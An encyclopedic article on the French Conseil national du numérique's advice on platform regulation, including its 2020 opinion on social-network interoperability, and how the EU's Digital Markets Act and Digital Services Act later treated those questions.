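# The Conseil national du numérique on the EU Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act

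## The council and the two European laws

The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum, roughly "national digital council") was an independent commission that advised the French government on digital policy from 2011 until a council for AI and digital affairs replaced it. From 2018, its work on large online platforms coincided with the European Union's preparation of two laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The council took no part in drafting them, but it could publish advice, which French ministers could take to Brussels or ignore. Its main text on the subject, an opinion on connecting social networks to one another, dates from July 2020, five months before the two drafts appeared.

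### An adviser without powers

The government created the council by decree on 29 April 2011. The President of the Republic appointed its first eighteen members, who came from the industry's branches: equipment makers, telecoms, software, e-commerce and social networks. In answer to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the government described the council as a commission whose opinions were purely advisory.

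A second decree, of 8 December 2017, widened the council's missions and changed its make-up. According to CNNum's *Bilan de mandature 2018* (2020), its activity report for 2018–2020, the council then had thirty unpaid members on renewable two-year terms, drawn in equal numbers from business, research and civil society, alongside two deputies and two senators. The decree attached it to the minister for digital affairs. That minister or the Prime Minister could refer questions to it, and a majority of the members could also decide to take up a subject themselves. Its running budget for 2019 was €106,798, which can hardly have covered the salaries of its secretariat, which had eleven people in October 2020. The council's independence was therefore limited, since the government chose its members and funded it, though the members decided their own conclusions.

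Under CNNum's *Règlement intérieur et charte éthique du Conseil national du numérique* (2018), an opinion became the council's own when a plenary meeting adopted it by a majority of votes cast, with at least half the members taking part. The president, the vice-presidents and the secretary general could speak in the council's name. Other members could speak as members when presenting work they had contributed to, but needed permission for anything else. Five or more dissenters could ask for space to publish a contrary view. A plenary opinion, an officer's evidence to parliament and an article signed by one member therefore carry different weights, and only the plenary opinion commits the council as a body.

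Two of the council's mandates are relevant to the European laws. The Prime Minister appointed the first group of thirty in May 2018, and CNNum (2018) reported its opening session on 4 July. The council's president was Salwa Toko, the founder of Becomtech, an association that works for gender parity in computing. The vice-president was Gilles Babinet, an entrepreneur who had been the council's first president in 2011, and the secretary general was Charles-Pierre Astolfi. This group wrote the July 2020 opinion.

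The second group took over on 11 February 2021, under Babinet and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, a banker who had sat on Toko's council while running the Crédit du Nord group. Jean Cattan became secretary general. The press kit, CNNum's *Renouvellement du Conseil national du numérique* (2021), lists 21 people, four of them parliamentarians. Entrepreneurs had been prominent in 2018; the new list had more people like the philosopher Anne Alombert, the linguist and psychologist Justine Cassell and the logician Gilles Dowek. Only three of the seventeen ordinary members had served under Toko, so the council that commented on the drafts during the negotiations had mostly different members from the one that had advised before the drafts existed. Annie Blandin and Henri Isaac, who had led the work on the 2020 opinion, were not among the three.

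### What the two laws do

The DMA deals with economic power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates certain companies as gatekeepers because businesses depend on their services to reach users. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules. For example, they may not rank their own products above rivals' products, and they must give business customers access to the data their sales generate.

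The DSA covers the content on online services and how their operators handle it. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content and give users a way to contest moderation decisions. Marketplaces must also know who their sellers are. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which the Commission designates for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must submit to independent audits and must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms to society as a whole, such as the spread of disinformation around an election.

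The Commission consulted the public from June to September 2020 and published both proposals on 15 December 2020. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the DMA in March 2022 and on the DSA in April, while France held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. The EU formally adopted both laws later that year.

In mid-2020, "Digital Services Act" was still the name for the whole package, and nobody outside the Commission could be sure how it would be divided. In July 2020 the council asked for special rules on the largest platforms and, according to CNNum's later summary of the opinion, placed them "notably" within the Digital Services Act. Much of what it had in mind falls under the law now called the DMA, so a search for the DMA by name in the council's 2020 texts will miss its views on the subject.

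### Four terms, and a telephone call

The council's argument turns on four ideas, all of them familiar from the telephone.

Interoperability lets users of one service exchange messages or content directly with users of another. A customer of one telephone operator can call a customer of another without knowing which operator that person uses, but most social networks do not offer anything similar.

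Data portability is a user's right to take a copy of their data from one service to another, without a continuing link between the two. For example, a customer who changes phone operators could take a copy of their address book, but if the two networks did not connect, they could no longer call the people in it.

In that unconnected world, the larger operator would eventually sign up nearly everyone because of the network effect, which means that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This also makes leaving hard. A dissatisfied customer stays because their friends are there, and the friends stay for the same reason.

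Telephone networks connect with each other largely because regulators require operators to carry each other's calls. This is ex ante regulation, which imposes duties in advance, without anyone first having to prove an abuse. It is "asymmetric" when it binds only the largest firms. Under ordinary competition law, an authority steps in after the fact and has to define the market, establish that the firm dominates it and show that the conduct harmed competition. Where network effects can let one firm take over a market within a few years, the remedy may come after its competitors are gone.

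### From neutrality to fairness

The council had been working on this problem since 2013. In July of that year, three ministers asked it about the Commission's antitrust case against Google and whether net neutrality could extend to platforms. Net neutrality means that network operators carry all traffic without discriminating between senders or kinds of content. The council had defended it in its first opinion that year. A working group of ten members then brought together more than a hundred participants, including large platforms and companies that had complained about Google. The members adopted the resulting opinion on 20 May 2014 (CNNum, 2014) and delivered it to the government in June. The English summary, *Platform Neutrality* (CNNum, 2014), calls platforms "the new entrance doors of the digital society".

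CNNum's *Neutralité des plateformes* (2014) describes a platform's development in three stages. The platform first attracts users with something useful, such as search or email. It then earns money by selling businesses visibility to those users. By this time its owner knows a great deal about what people look for and buy, and the businesses have come to depend on the platform. In the third stage, the owner may enter those businesses' markets. The council described Google as at once an example, a partner and a threat, but declined to treat this pattern as unique to Google.

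A thematic annex, which the council published to explain the opinion without replacing it, adds that an authority has nothing to watch before a platform reaches critical mass, and that afterwards "it is often too late". This is most of the case for ex ante regulation, made six years before the two European laws were proposed. But the fourteen recommendations only partly follow this reasoning. Many would make better use of existing consumer, commercial and competition law, or would work through information and reputation. The most distinctive called for public, private or volunteer-run rating agencies to score platforms on criteria such as the clarity of their terms of use, the stability of the technical interfaces that outside developers rely on, interoperability and portability. Public funders and purchasers could then take the scores into account.

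Other recommendations were firmer. The council wanted platforms to give minimum notice before changing conditions on which other companies' businesses depended. It wanted search engines to show whether a result was an advertisement, a general algorithmic choice, a personalised one or a preference for the host's own service. Recommendation 7 would "impose" the portability and interoperability of data. This is the boldest recommendation in the document, but it is only one sentence long, with nothing on which services it would bind or who would set the technical standard. It also concerns data, whereas the later debate was about messages and posts passing between people on different networks. The council's 2020 opinion was much more hesitant, which looks like the result of working out the details rather than a retreat.

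The 2014 annex acknowledges a weakness in the idea of "neutrality". A search engine exists to put some results above others, so a neutral ranking is close to a contradiction. The annex instead treats a platform as a kind of adviser, which fails its users when it serves its own interest while claiming to serve theirs. For example, a shop would fail its customers if it recommended goods it needed to clear and presented them as matched to the customers' tastes. The French word for this standard is *loyauté*, usually translated as fairness.

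Fairness became the council's main term in its next large report, *Ambition numérique* (2015), published on 18 June 2015. The report came out of a national consultation on digital policy that the Prime Minister had asked the council to run. According to the council's Yann Bonnet (2016), the consultation lasted from October 2014 to February 2015 and produced seventy proposals. CNNum's *Rapport d'activité 2014-2015* (2015) counts 17,678 online contributions and about 5,000 participants. In the preface to *Ambition numérique*, Benoît Thieulin, then the council's president, listed the principles it wanted to see in law, including net neutrality and platform fairness. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the council explained that neutrality was meant for the lower layers of the network and fairness for companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon that operate on top of them.

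*Loyauté des plateformes* (2015), a short CNNum fact sheet from later that year, sets out most clearly what fairness required. A platform had to be transparent enough for outsiders to compare what it promised with what it did. Between businesses, the principle also covered the economic terms of access to the platform and the conditions on which its operator opened services to third parties. A bill then before parliament, which became the law for a "digital Republic", took up part of this principle.

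CNNum (2016) called the 2015 report a stable base for later work. In a submission to ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, CNNum's *Contribution du Conseil national du numérique à la Revue stratégique de l'ARCEP* (2015) mentioned the proposed rating agency, by then a European one, and noted that the economy minister had asked officials to work on criteria. But in December 2016, more than two years after the council had proposed scoring platforms, there was still no agreed method for doing so. The council received a new request that month to devise a method for assessing fairness because, as CNNum (2017) explained, researchers, campaigners and several regulators still found that hard evidence about platforms' practices was lacking.

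### The national consultation of 2018–2019

In July 2018 Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, launched the *états généraux des nouvelles régulations numériques*, a national consultation on new rules for the platform economy. Officials, parliamentarians, academics and council members prepared options until November. From January to May 2019 the council ran the public phase on six themes, including illegal content, platform workers and competition. The first three themes, which closed in March, drew 581 participants and nearly 700 contributions online.

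CNNum's *États généraux des nouvelles régulations numériques* (2019) summarises what contributors wrote and opens with a warning that it does not reflect the positions of the council or its members. The competition strand is sometimes misread as an early statement of the council's views. It does not measure public opinion either, since it had fewer than six hundred participants, who were self-selected. It is useful as a record of the arguments in circulation when, according to the same document, no legislation specific to the most powerful platforms was yet planned.

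The government had put forward a modest option, which was to keep competition law and improve it, mainly by having the authorities examine takeovers of young innovative firms more closely. Contributors explained that French merger control applied above certain turnover thresholds, so a start-up with no revenue yet fell below them however much the buyer paid. Some proposed adding a test based on the purchase price, and others proposed a power to review mergers after completion. Several objected that an early sale can be good for the start-up and that the state should not obstruct a lawful purchase.

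The larger disagreement was over whether to go beyond competition law. One camp wanted special rules for "systemic" companies, meaning firms that control unavoidable routes to customers, often at several layers at once: the device, the cloud services behind it, the data, and the search engine or social network where businesses need to be visible. Some in this camp also compared certain data to essential infrastructure, which a newcomer needs and cannot realistically reproduce, and suggested that firms hand it to public bodies for redistribution. The opposing camp preferred to regulate sector by sector. They pointed out that Airbnb competes with hotels and Uber with taxis, and that the two have different costs, uses and existing rules. The DMA later targeted the kind of companies the first camp had in mind, though its duties apply to particular services of each gatekeeper.

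Contributors agreed more about enforcement. They described authorities short of technical experts, cases that lasted too long, and companies that did not fully keep commitments they had made during an investigation. Some said that few businesses complained to the competition authority because they feared retaliation from the platform they depended on. This matters for the choice between the two kinds of regulation, since a system that relies on complaints works badly when the victims are afraid to make them.

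Proposals for an observatory of platforms, similar to the 2014 rating agency, received less support. The Commission had set one up in 2018, but it was not yet operating, so several contributors advised waiting to see whether it would be useful.

Nearly all contributors wanted consumers to have clearer information about personal data and algorithms, which had been the core of the council's fairness doctrine. Some thought this was not enough, because users gain little from knowing exactly how a service treats them if they cannot leave it. These contributors asked for measures to make switching easier, in particular through interoperable data, but did not explain how this would work or what risks it might pose to users' privacy or security. In January 2020 the council took up the question on its own initiative, using social networks as the test case.

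## The 2020 opinion on connecting social networks

The Conseil national du numérique published *Concurrence et régulation des plateformes* on 6 July 2020. The two members who led the work were Annie Blandin, a law professor at IMT Atlantique, and Henri Isaac, a management scholar at Université Paris-Dauphine who also chaired the think tank Renaissance Numérique. They wanted to know whether the law should require interoperability between social networks and, if so, which networks and functions it should cover.

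### The inquiry

The council heard 21 named people and a team from Facebook's privacy policy staff. Two Google employees spoke for the Data Transfer Project, in which Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter were building a way to move users' data directly between services. Developers came from Mastodon, for short posts, and PeerTube, for video, two networks that run on many independent servers. The council also heard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web; La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association; Arcep, the telecoms regulator; CNIL, the data-protection authority; and civil servants from the economy ministry. The council's list of those it heard includes no consumer association, although much of the argument concerned what ordinary users want. The council did not attribute most remarks, so readers often cannot tell whether a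 point came from Facebook or from one of its critics.

The opinion addressed the network effect, arguing that a network's reach matters more to people choosing one than ease of use or privacy. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook had 2.6 billion monthly users, and the same company owned WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, with between one and two billion each. Mastodon claimed just over three million accounts in 2019. The council also cited the British competition authority, which had found that Facebook cut back interfaces that once let people invite friends to other apps or post on several platforms at once.

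The French Senate was already considering a bill on consumers' free choice online, tabled in October 2019. Under the bill, Arcep could impose interoperability where the lack of it hampered people's ability to use online services and communicate through them. Providers could still cite security or the proper working of the service as grounds for refusing. Blandin and Isaac gave evidence to the Senate on 8 January 2020, and the Senate passed the bill at first reading on 19 February. Two weeks before that vote, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and its adviser on draft laws, had suggested that EU legislation would probably serve users better because the services operate worldwide, and the Conseil national du numérique came to agree.

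### What a user keeps after leaving

Suppose Claire leaves network A, where her friends are, for network B. The right to data portability already lets her take a copy of her contact list as it stood that day. But B's software may not be able to read the file, and if the list holds only names, the software cannot distinguish her friends from other people with the same names. Even with a perfect file, she cannot write from B to anyone who stayed on A.

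The council set out three options that go further, and legislators could combine them. Option 1 would connect the two networks' social graphs, the maps of who is connected to whom. Claire could find her contacts on B, invite those who had not joined, and perhaps have the list update automatically when she made new friends. To respect data-protection law, the networks would link only her contacts rather than merge their entire maps. Most of the people the council heard thought this was not enough, because Claire still could not reach friends without an account on B.

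Option 2 would let Claire keep exchanging private messages with friends on A, as email users do across providers, but she would no longer see what they post. Google Talk worked this way from 2005 to 2013. It used XMPP, an open standard for instant messaging, so its users could write to people on other compatible services until Google replaced it with Hangouts, a closed product.

Option 3 would restore the posts, in three degrees:

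- Under option 3.1 Claire could read, from B, public posts on A and those of her contacts. The council thought RSS, a simple standard for following a site's updates, could do this cheaply. YouTube already supported it, and Twitter once had.
- Under option 3.2 she could also publish from B to her friends on A. ActivityPub, a standard that the W3C recommended in 2018, already allowed this between decentralised networks, but the dominant networks did not use it.
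- Under option 3.3 she could comment on her friends' posts or "like" them, and they could do the same with hers.

With all of these in place, Claire would lose very little by leaving, which is why supporters like the idea and A's owner worries about it. The technical and legal difficulties also grow with each step. Claire can read a public post without an account, but to comment on one she may have to prove who she is and accept A's terms of use. Several people told the council that networks should open only well-established functions and keep new ones to themselves so they can stand out. The council pointed out that rivals copy new functions anyway, as they did with Snapchat's "stories".

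According to the council, the people it heard did not support opening every function, though La Quadrature du Net came close. Its *Proposition pour assurer l'interopérabilité des grandes plateformes en ligne* proposes a law that would let users of a large platform exchange information with outsiders as easily as with one another. The draft covers private messages, posts and reactions, so it combines options 2 to 3.3. The platform's owner could still rank and moderate posts, but those decisions would have no effect on other platforms.

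### Who controls the connection

The owner of a social network can open it to another network in two ways. The owner can offer an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that other companies' software may send to the network. Alternatively, both networks can adopt a common protocol, a published set of rules that a standards body maintains and anyone may implement.

An advantage of an API is that a law can require only the largest firms to provide one and let small networks choose whether to use it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital-rights groups, added that an API lets a dominant firm keep developing new functions. But the owner can also change or close it. Facebook opened its chat service to outside software between 2010 and 2015 and then shut the interface, and any small network that had built on it would have lost the connection.

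The decentralised networks preferred a common protocol. ActivityPub, for example, lets a Mastodon user comment on a PeerTube video and requires no licence fee. The disadvantage is that every network that wants to benefit must implement the protocol in the same way. The council favoured a protocol and suggested that a regulator could draw it up and impose it on the largest firms. The legal duty matters as much as the standard, because Google Talk also used an open protocol and Google dropped it when it no longer suited the company.

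### Objections and replies

In 2019, Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, had called interoperability "excessively aggressive" towards the large platforms' business model. If people can reach a network's users without having an account there, its owner learns less about them and shows them fewer advertisements, and advertising brought in 98.5% of Facebook's revenue. The technical costs looked low to moderate by comparison, although the dominant networks gave the council no view on them. One person proposed that networks share costs as telephone operators do, but this would not replace lost advertising revenue. Some supporters saw that loss as part of the purpose, because they wanted people to be able to leave services that depend on personal data. Both sides therefore largely agreed that interoperability would reduce advertising revenue, but disagreed about whether the state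 should protect it.

Others feared the opposite result, that interoperability would strengthen the dominant firm. Users of small networks would send their posts to the big one, where the audience is, and its owner would then collect data about people who had never joined. Some new networks also saw a connection to a giant as an intrusion into their systems. The council replied partly by pointing to existing law, under which the big network's owner should not use people's activity for targeted advertising without their consent. But it noted that CNIL had issued a formal notice in 2017 over the transfer of data from WhatsApp to Facebook, so this protection depended on enforcement. Small networks could stay out, because the duty to interoperate would bind only the largest. The council did not address the harder part of the objection, that the larger audience would draw users' posts to the big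 network.

French users had 6.8 social media accounts on average, which one critic took as a sign that they already move easily between services and do not need interoperability. But having many accounts does not show that people can easily close one, since someone may use six other networks and still keep Facebook because her family is there. Another critic thought that people stay because the design is addictive, in which case connecting the networks would change little. A further objection was that interoperability would force people to merge their private and professional identities. One supporter replied that telephone customers can have two numbers on connected networks.

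End-to-end encryption raised a more technical problem. The sender's app locks each message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient can unlock it, so even the operator of the messaging service cannot read it. When Claire writes from B to a friend on A, B's app needs to get the friend's key from A, which another company runs. The council described this as a real difficulty but did not propose a solution.

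The last major objection to interoperability concerned responsibility for data. With portability, one company gives another a copy of a user's data, and the recipient becomes responsible for that copy. The first company has no say in what happens to it. With interoperability, data moves continuously in both directions, so both companies may be responsible at once. If a user's message leaks, they may not know which company to complain to, especially if either uses subcontractors.

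La Quadrature and EDRi answered the privacy objections by proposing that users decide whether to connect to another network. In EDRi's version, users would also choose which functions to share, such as public posts or direct messages. Mastodon already offered ways to restrict exchanges with particular platforms. Both groups also argued that users currently have little free choice, because the network effect keeps them on services that treat them poorly. Letting users decide is a good answer to the fear of losing control over data, but it leaves open who is liable when something goes wrong. The council remained doubtful that users, or even new networks, would want to connect in this way.

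### What the council recommended

The council advised the government to start by examining how data portability was working. It hoped that the Data Transfer Project, especially if it included contact lists, might partly offset the network effect. Only after that examination, and only if the government still wanted a duty of interoperability, did the council say what the duty should look like:

- It should form part of a wider European reform, notably the Digital Services Act, with ex ante rules for the largest platforms.
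- It should bind only "systemic" social networks, those that people can hardly avoid.
- It should be minimal, and begin with either messaging (option 2) or the reading of posts (option 3.1).
- After a trial period, the European Commission should decide, in agreement with national regulators, whether to renew, strengthen or withdraw it.

The council also wanted everyone affected to be consulted before any such law. It suggested that Arcep could supervise messaging and that Arcom, the planned audiovisual regulator, could supervise posts, with CNIL involved in either case. In a signed foreword, Isaac called interoperability desirable but insufficient on its own. The formal recommendations are less supportive, since they do not ask the government to introduce it.

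The advice to begin with portability is the weakest part of the opinion, because portability leaves users cut off from the people who stay on the old network, as the council itself had reported. An examination could show whether people were transferring their data but could not remove that limit, and the council set no deadline for the examination. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a network engineer whom the council had heard, made a similar criticism on the day of publication in *Le rapport du CNNum sur l'interopérabilité pour les GAFA* (Bortzmeyer, 2020). He called the study thorough but complained that the council did not really decide, while delay helped the dominant firms. That is a little unfair, because the council did choose between the options and preferred a protocol. Bortzmeyer added that, at the launch, Snapchat's representative opposed any binding regulation, and Facebook's avoided a question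 about Messenger's abandonment of XMPP by calling it too technical.

Arcep took a firmer position in September 2020, in its response to the Commission's consultation. It asked for ex ante European rules on "structuring" platforms, with a set of remedies modelled on telecoms regulation. One remedy was interoperability, which regulators would apply case by case and in proportion to the problem. Like the council, Arcep wanted the rules to cover only a few firms, but it asked for the regulatory power without waiting to see what portability achieved.

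### Article 7 of the DMA

The EU adopted a requirement to connect messaging services in 2022. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, Article 7 of the DMA obliges a gatekeeper to connect its messaging service, free of charge, to any provider in the EU that makes a reasonable request. The gatekeeper must publish its technical and general terms in a "reference offer" and have the connection working within three months of a request. The duty expands in stages, which the Commission counts from when it designates the company as a gatekeeper. It designated Meta, the owner of Facebook, for WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023.

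| What users of different services can exchange | WhatsApp deadline | Messenger deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Messages and files in groups | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | September 2027 |

The Digital Markets Act's messaging rule is close to the council's option 2, since both impose a European duty, in stages, on only the largest firms. Unlike option 2, it excludes social networks, so a user could message a friend on WhatsApp from another app but could not read that friend's Instagram posts there. The legislators also did not wait for a study of portability, and they let the gatekeeper set the technical terms, whereas the council had preferred a common protocol.

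The resemblance is not evidence that the council influenced the text, because any legislator would have found it easier to start with messaging. A 2018 European telecoms directive already allowed national regulators to impose interoperability on widely used messaging services. The council noted that the directive could support option 2 but did not cover posts on social networks.

### WhatsApp opens to other apps

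Meta (2024) announced in March 2024 that outside providers would have to sign an agreement with it before they could connect. In *An Update on How We’re Building Safe and Secure Third-Party Chats*, published that September, Meta said it planned to add groups in 2025 and calls in 2027. The first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, both small, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, twenty months after the first deadline. According to Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025), European users must turn the function on themselves, and the other app must provide the same level of end-to-end encryption as WhatsApp. So the encryption problem of 2020 could be solved, at least for partners willing to meet WhatsApp's standard.

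Group chats took longer. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Meta had opened them, about fifteen months after the legal deadline. Only BirdyChat, by then renamed Balsio, supported them. Meta had said that groups would follow once its partners were ready, and the delay does not prove a breach, because the duty depends on a request from another provider. Stan pointed out, however, that Meta had still named only two partners, neither of them a major rival. The law prevents Meta from simply cutting off access, as Facebook did with its chat interface in 2015, but it cannot make a large competitor connect.

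### The decision not to include social networks

The DMA required the Commission to consider whether Article 7 should also cover social networks. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), dated 28 April 2026, concluded that it was "too early". The Commission's reasons were that an outside study had found mixed evidence, with greater technical complexity than for messaging and limited demand from individuals and businesses, and that the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to support a conclusion. According to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026), the study also mentioned a risk of further entrenching firms that were already strong. The council had recorded this risk among the main objections six years earlier.

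*DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had also seen no need for an extension. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, disagreed. Its *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) makes the same argument La Quadrature made in 2019, that people could move to a network with better privacy and still interact with friends who stayed behind.

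The finding on demand supports the council's doubts, but it is hard to know how strongly. Few people have used connected social networks, and the one working example, WhatsApp, connects them to apps that almost none of their friends use. The slow start also partly explains the Commission's second reason, since the Commission had less than six months of connected messaging to examine.

The review also contains some of the evidence on portability that the council had wanted to see first. More than forty companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had adopted new portability tools under the DMA, and users could transfer their posts and "likes" from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These figures show that other businesses find the data useful, but not how many people have used it to leave a social network. The European Commission must review the law every three years, so it should consider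 the question again by May 2029, after the September 2027 deadline for calls between WhatsApp and other services.

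## Which platforms are systemic, and what they must disclose

The Conseil national du numérique wanted any duty of interoperability to bind only "systemic" social networks. In its 2020 opinion, it argued that competition law's usual method, defining a market and asking which firm dominates it, was poorly suited to identifying them. Two services normally share a market if customers would readily replace one with the other, but the network effect keeps many people on a social network even if the service gets worse. Earlier decisions had also divided the field into narrow markets. The European Commission had put LinkedIn in a different market from personal networks, and Messenger in a different market from Facebook, while the German competition authority had treated YouTube as an entertainment service.

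### Seven signs and three thresholds

The council proposed looking for a combination of signs instead:

- The platform does something of public importance, such as controlling access to information.
- It benefits from massive network effects.
- Its owner holds a very large volume of data that others cannot replicate.
- Businesses and users can hardly avoid it, or its owner can set the market's rules.
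- Its owner knows far more about it than the regulator does.
- It affects society beyond the economy, including sensitive parts of social life.
- Its users depend on it.

Annie Blandin and Henri Isaac also wanted the definition to reflect effects on democracy and on how people think, but acknowledged that the notion still needed defining. The list does not specify how many signs are enough or how to weigh them, and it ends with "etc." The regulator's lack of information is an especially awkward test, because the regulator would have to prove how much it does not know. The council recommended combining qualities like these with numerical measures, such as market share and number of users, but proposed no figures.

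The EU's legislators did set figures. Under Article 3 of the DMA, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

- It had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
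- It reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

The Digital Markets Act lists the types of service it covers, so the Commission does not have to define a market first. It could therefore designate both Facebook and LinkedIn as social networks in 2023, although its merger decisions had placed them in separate markets.

The DMA's numerical thresholds create only a presumption. In October 2024 the Commission accepted that X, formerly Twitter, was not an important route for businesses to reach customers, even though the company had reported meeting the thresholds. In April 2024 it had designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to meet them, because businesses and users were locked in. When the Commission designates a service below the thresholds, it considers network effects, data advantages and the difficulty of leaving, so the DMA includes several of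 the council's signs.

The DSA has no such flexibility. Its threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of a platform's revenue or power over its users. The threshold measures reach, and it is quick to apply and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the count. But it can exclude influential platforms. Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, which kept it out of the category. Its channels can broadcast to an unlimited audience, and another four million users would hardly change their influence on what people know about a war or an election. Under the council's criteria, a regulator could at least have argued that Telegram was systemic. The count also comes from Telegram itself, and the *Financial Times* reported in August 2024 that the Commission was checking it.

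The council would have used a platform's effects on society and democracy to decide which platforms to regulate. The DSA instead selects platforms by size and then requires their operators to study those effects. This approach is easier to enforce, because an operator cannot escape its duties by denying that it influences democracy, but a smaller platform with a large influence has none of these duties.

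### The online hate bill of 2019

The council had already warned about judging platforms by size alone. On 11 March 2019 Laetitia Avia, a member of the Assemblée nationale, proposed a bill against online hate that gave large platforms 24 hours after a user's report to remove "manifestly" hateful content. The broadcasting regulator could fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover if they failed to do so.

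The Conseil national du numérique replied ten days later with *Le CNNum exprime ses interrogations sur la proposition de loi* (2019), which supported the bill's aim but set out ten concerns. The central concern was that companies would remove anything doubtful, because they risked a very large fine for leaving a hateful post online but no penalty for removing a lawful one. The council wanted judges to keep a fundamental role, with more money for the courts, clear definitions and effective appeals.

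The council also asked the government to regulate "the systems themselves", not only the content. It reasoned that a post often does its damage because the platform spreads it so widely, so the law should address how content goes viral. It wanted platforms to be fair and transparent, but did not specify what they should disclose about their algorithms. It did want the authorities to require impact studies of how effective and reliable automated filters were, because whether a post is hateful often depends on context, which software may misread.

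The council anticipated the European debate on two further points. For companies that operate across borders, it preferred European harmonisation to a collection of national laws like the one Germany had already passed on illegal content. It also warned that measuring impact only by the number of users reached would encourage people to move to smaller platforms to avoid the rules. Telegram occupied much the same gap five years later.

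Some of these concerns also came up in the national consultation. The Conseil national du numérique's *États généraux du numérique* (2020) reports that the strand on illegal content ran from 14 January to 4 March 2019 and drew more than 130 participants and nearly 250 contributions. It closed a week before the bill appeared, so contributors were responding to the government's general options. Some feared "private censorship" and thought a political group might report its opponents' posts in bulk. A few proposed making abusive reporting an offence. One participant noted that some political movements had avoided having their posts removed by using sites and platforms not owned by the American technology giants. Most contributors opposed a new legal status between host and publisher, partly because they thought it would soon be out of date. The council noted in its March position that many contributors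 shared its wish for clear definitions and quick appeals.

The council continued to oppose the bill through the summer. On 2 July it signed Internet Society France's *Lettre ouverte collective appelant à garantir nos libertés publiques* (2019) with other organisations, including the national bar council and the Ligue des droits de l'homme. In a contribution that November to the national human-rights commission, the Conseil national du numérique (2022) wrote that the letter had called for a thorough revision of the bill to rebalance the roles of judges and private companies. The council attributed only to "certain members" the view that the bill might be unconstitutional because companies would remove posts without a judge's involvement.

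Parliament passed the bill in May 2020, and on 18 June the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, struck down the 24-hour rule. It found that the rule would encourage platforms to remove lawful content, and objected that no judge would decide what was illegal. The ruling supports the Conseil national du numérique's reasoning, but does not show that the council influenced the outcome, since it was one of many critics.

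### The new council steps back

The co-chairs of the next council appeared before an Assemblée nationale inquiry on 6 May 2021, five months after the Commission published its two drafts. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (2021), contains no specific demand about either draft. Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles told the inquiry that the council would not directly address how to regulate platforms, since the state already had experts for that. She considered regulation obviously necessary but never sufficient. She mainly called for education, starting in primary school, so that people would understand algorithms, data collection and how Google ranks pages.

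Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, asked whether laws like the DSA and DMA were effective or whether Europe should compete instead. Gilles Babinet replied mostly about research, investment and European defence, partly in a personal capacity. His reply reflected a deliberate change in the council's role. Under Salwa Toko, the council had examined bills and remedies in detail, but the new council wanted to study how digital technology affects people. It was still willing to take up a specific subject if the government asked.

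In its annual report for 2021–2022, the Conseil national du numérique (2022) mentions ten parliamentary hearings of its members on subjects including the DSA and DMA. But none of the five dossiers it lists is devoted to either law, and its requests about platforms come from two dossiers on broader subjects.

The Conseil national du numérique published *Récits et contre-récits* in June 2021, ten months before a presidential election. The report, led by Adrien Basdevant and Rahaf Harfoush, traced how people create, believe and share false information. It called for more transparency about the algorithms that rank information and for letting users adjust recommendations to their preferences. It also called on platforms to release data from earlier elections so that researchers and governments could learn from past disinformation campaigns and prepare for new ones.

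The second dossier, the Conseil national du numérique's *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* (January 2022), by Anne Alombert and Olga Kokshagina, put forward twelve measures for debate rather than as recommendations. They included a right to know how a service is designed to capture attention and a right to configure what content one sees and from whom. At a public event in February, recorded in the Conseil's *Civilisation numérique. Ouvrons le débat !* (2022), Alombert explained that many services earn money by selling attention to advertisers, and hold it with techniques that exploit cognitive biases before people have time to reflect. Warning people to be careful is therefore not enough, she argued, and Kokshagina suggested penalties for abusive design.

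### What the DSA requires, and how it is enforced

The DSA does not give judges the central role the council wanted in 2019. Platforms still decide first whether to remove a post, but they face no general 24-hour deadline. Users can appeal to the company, an independent dispute body or a court. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, which partly addresses the fear of mass reporting.

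The council's request to regulate systems as well as content was much more successful. Under Article 34, operators of very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before launching functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and users' mental well-being. Operators must consider how recommender systems and moderation contribute, which partly provides the impact studies proposed in 2019. Article 35, which the council returned to in 2024, requires operators to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing the design or the algorithm.

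In February 2026 the Commission applied these two articles to the problem that Alombert and Kokshagina had described, and reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users, including children, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final ruling, but they show that the Commission reads Article 35 as covering the basic design of a service. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commission had opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding functions from the chatbot Grok. It had also widened an existing investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system.

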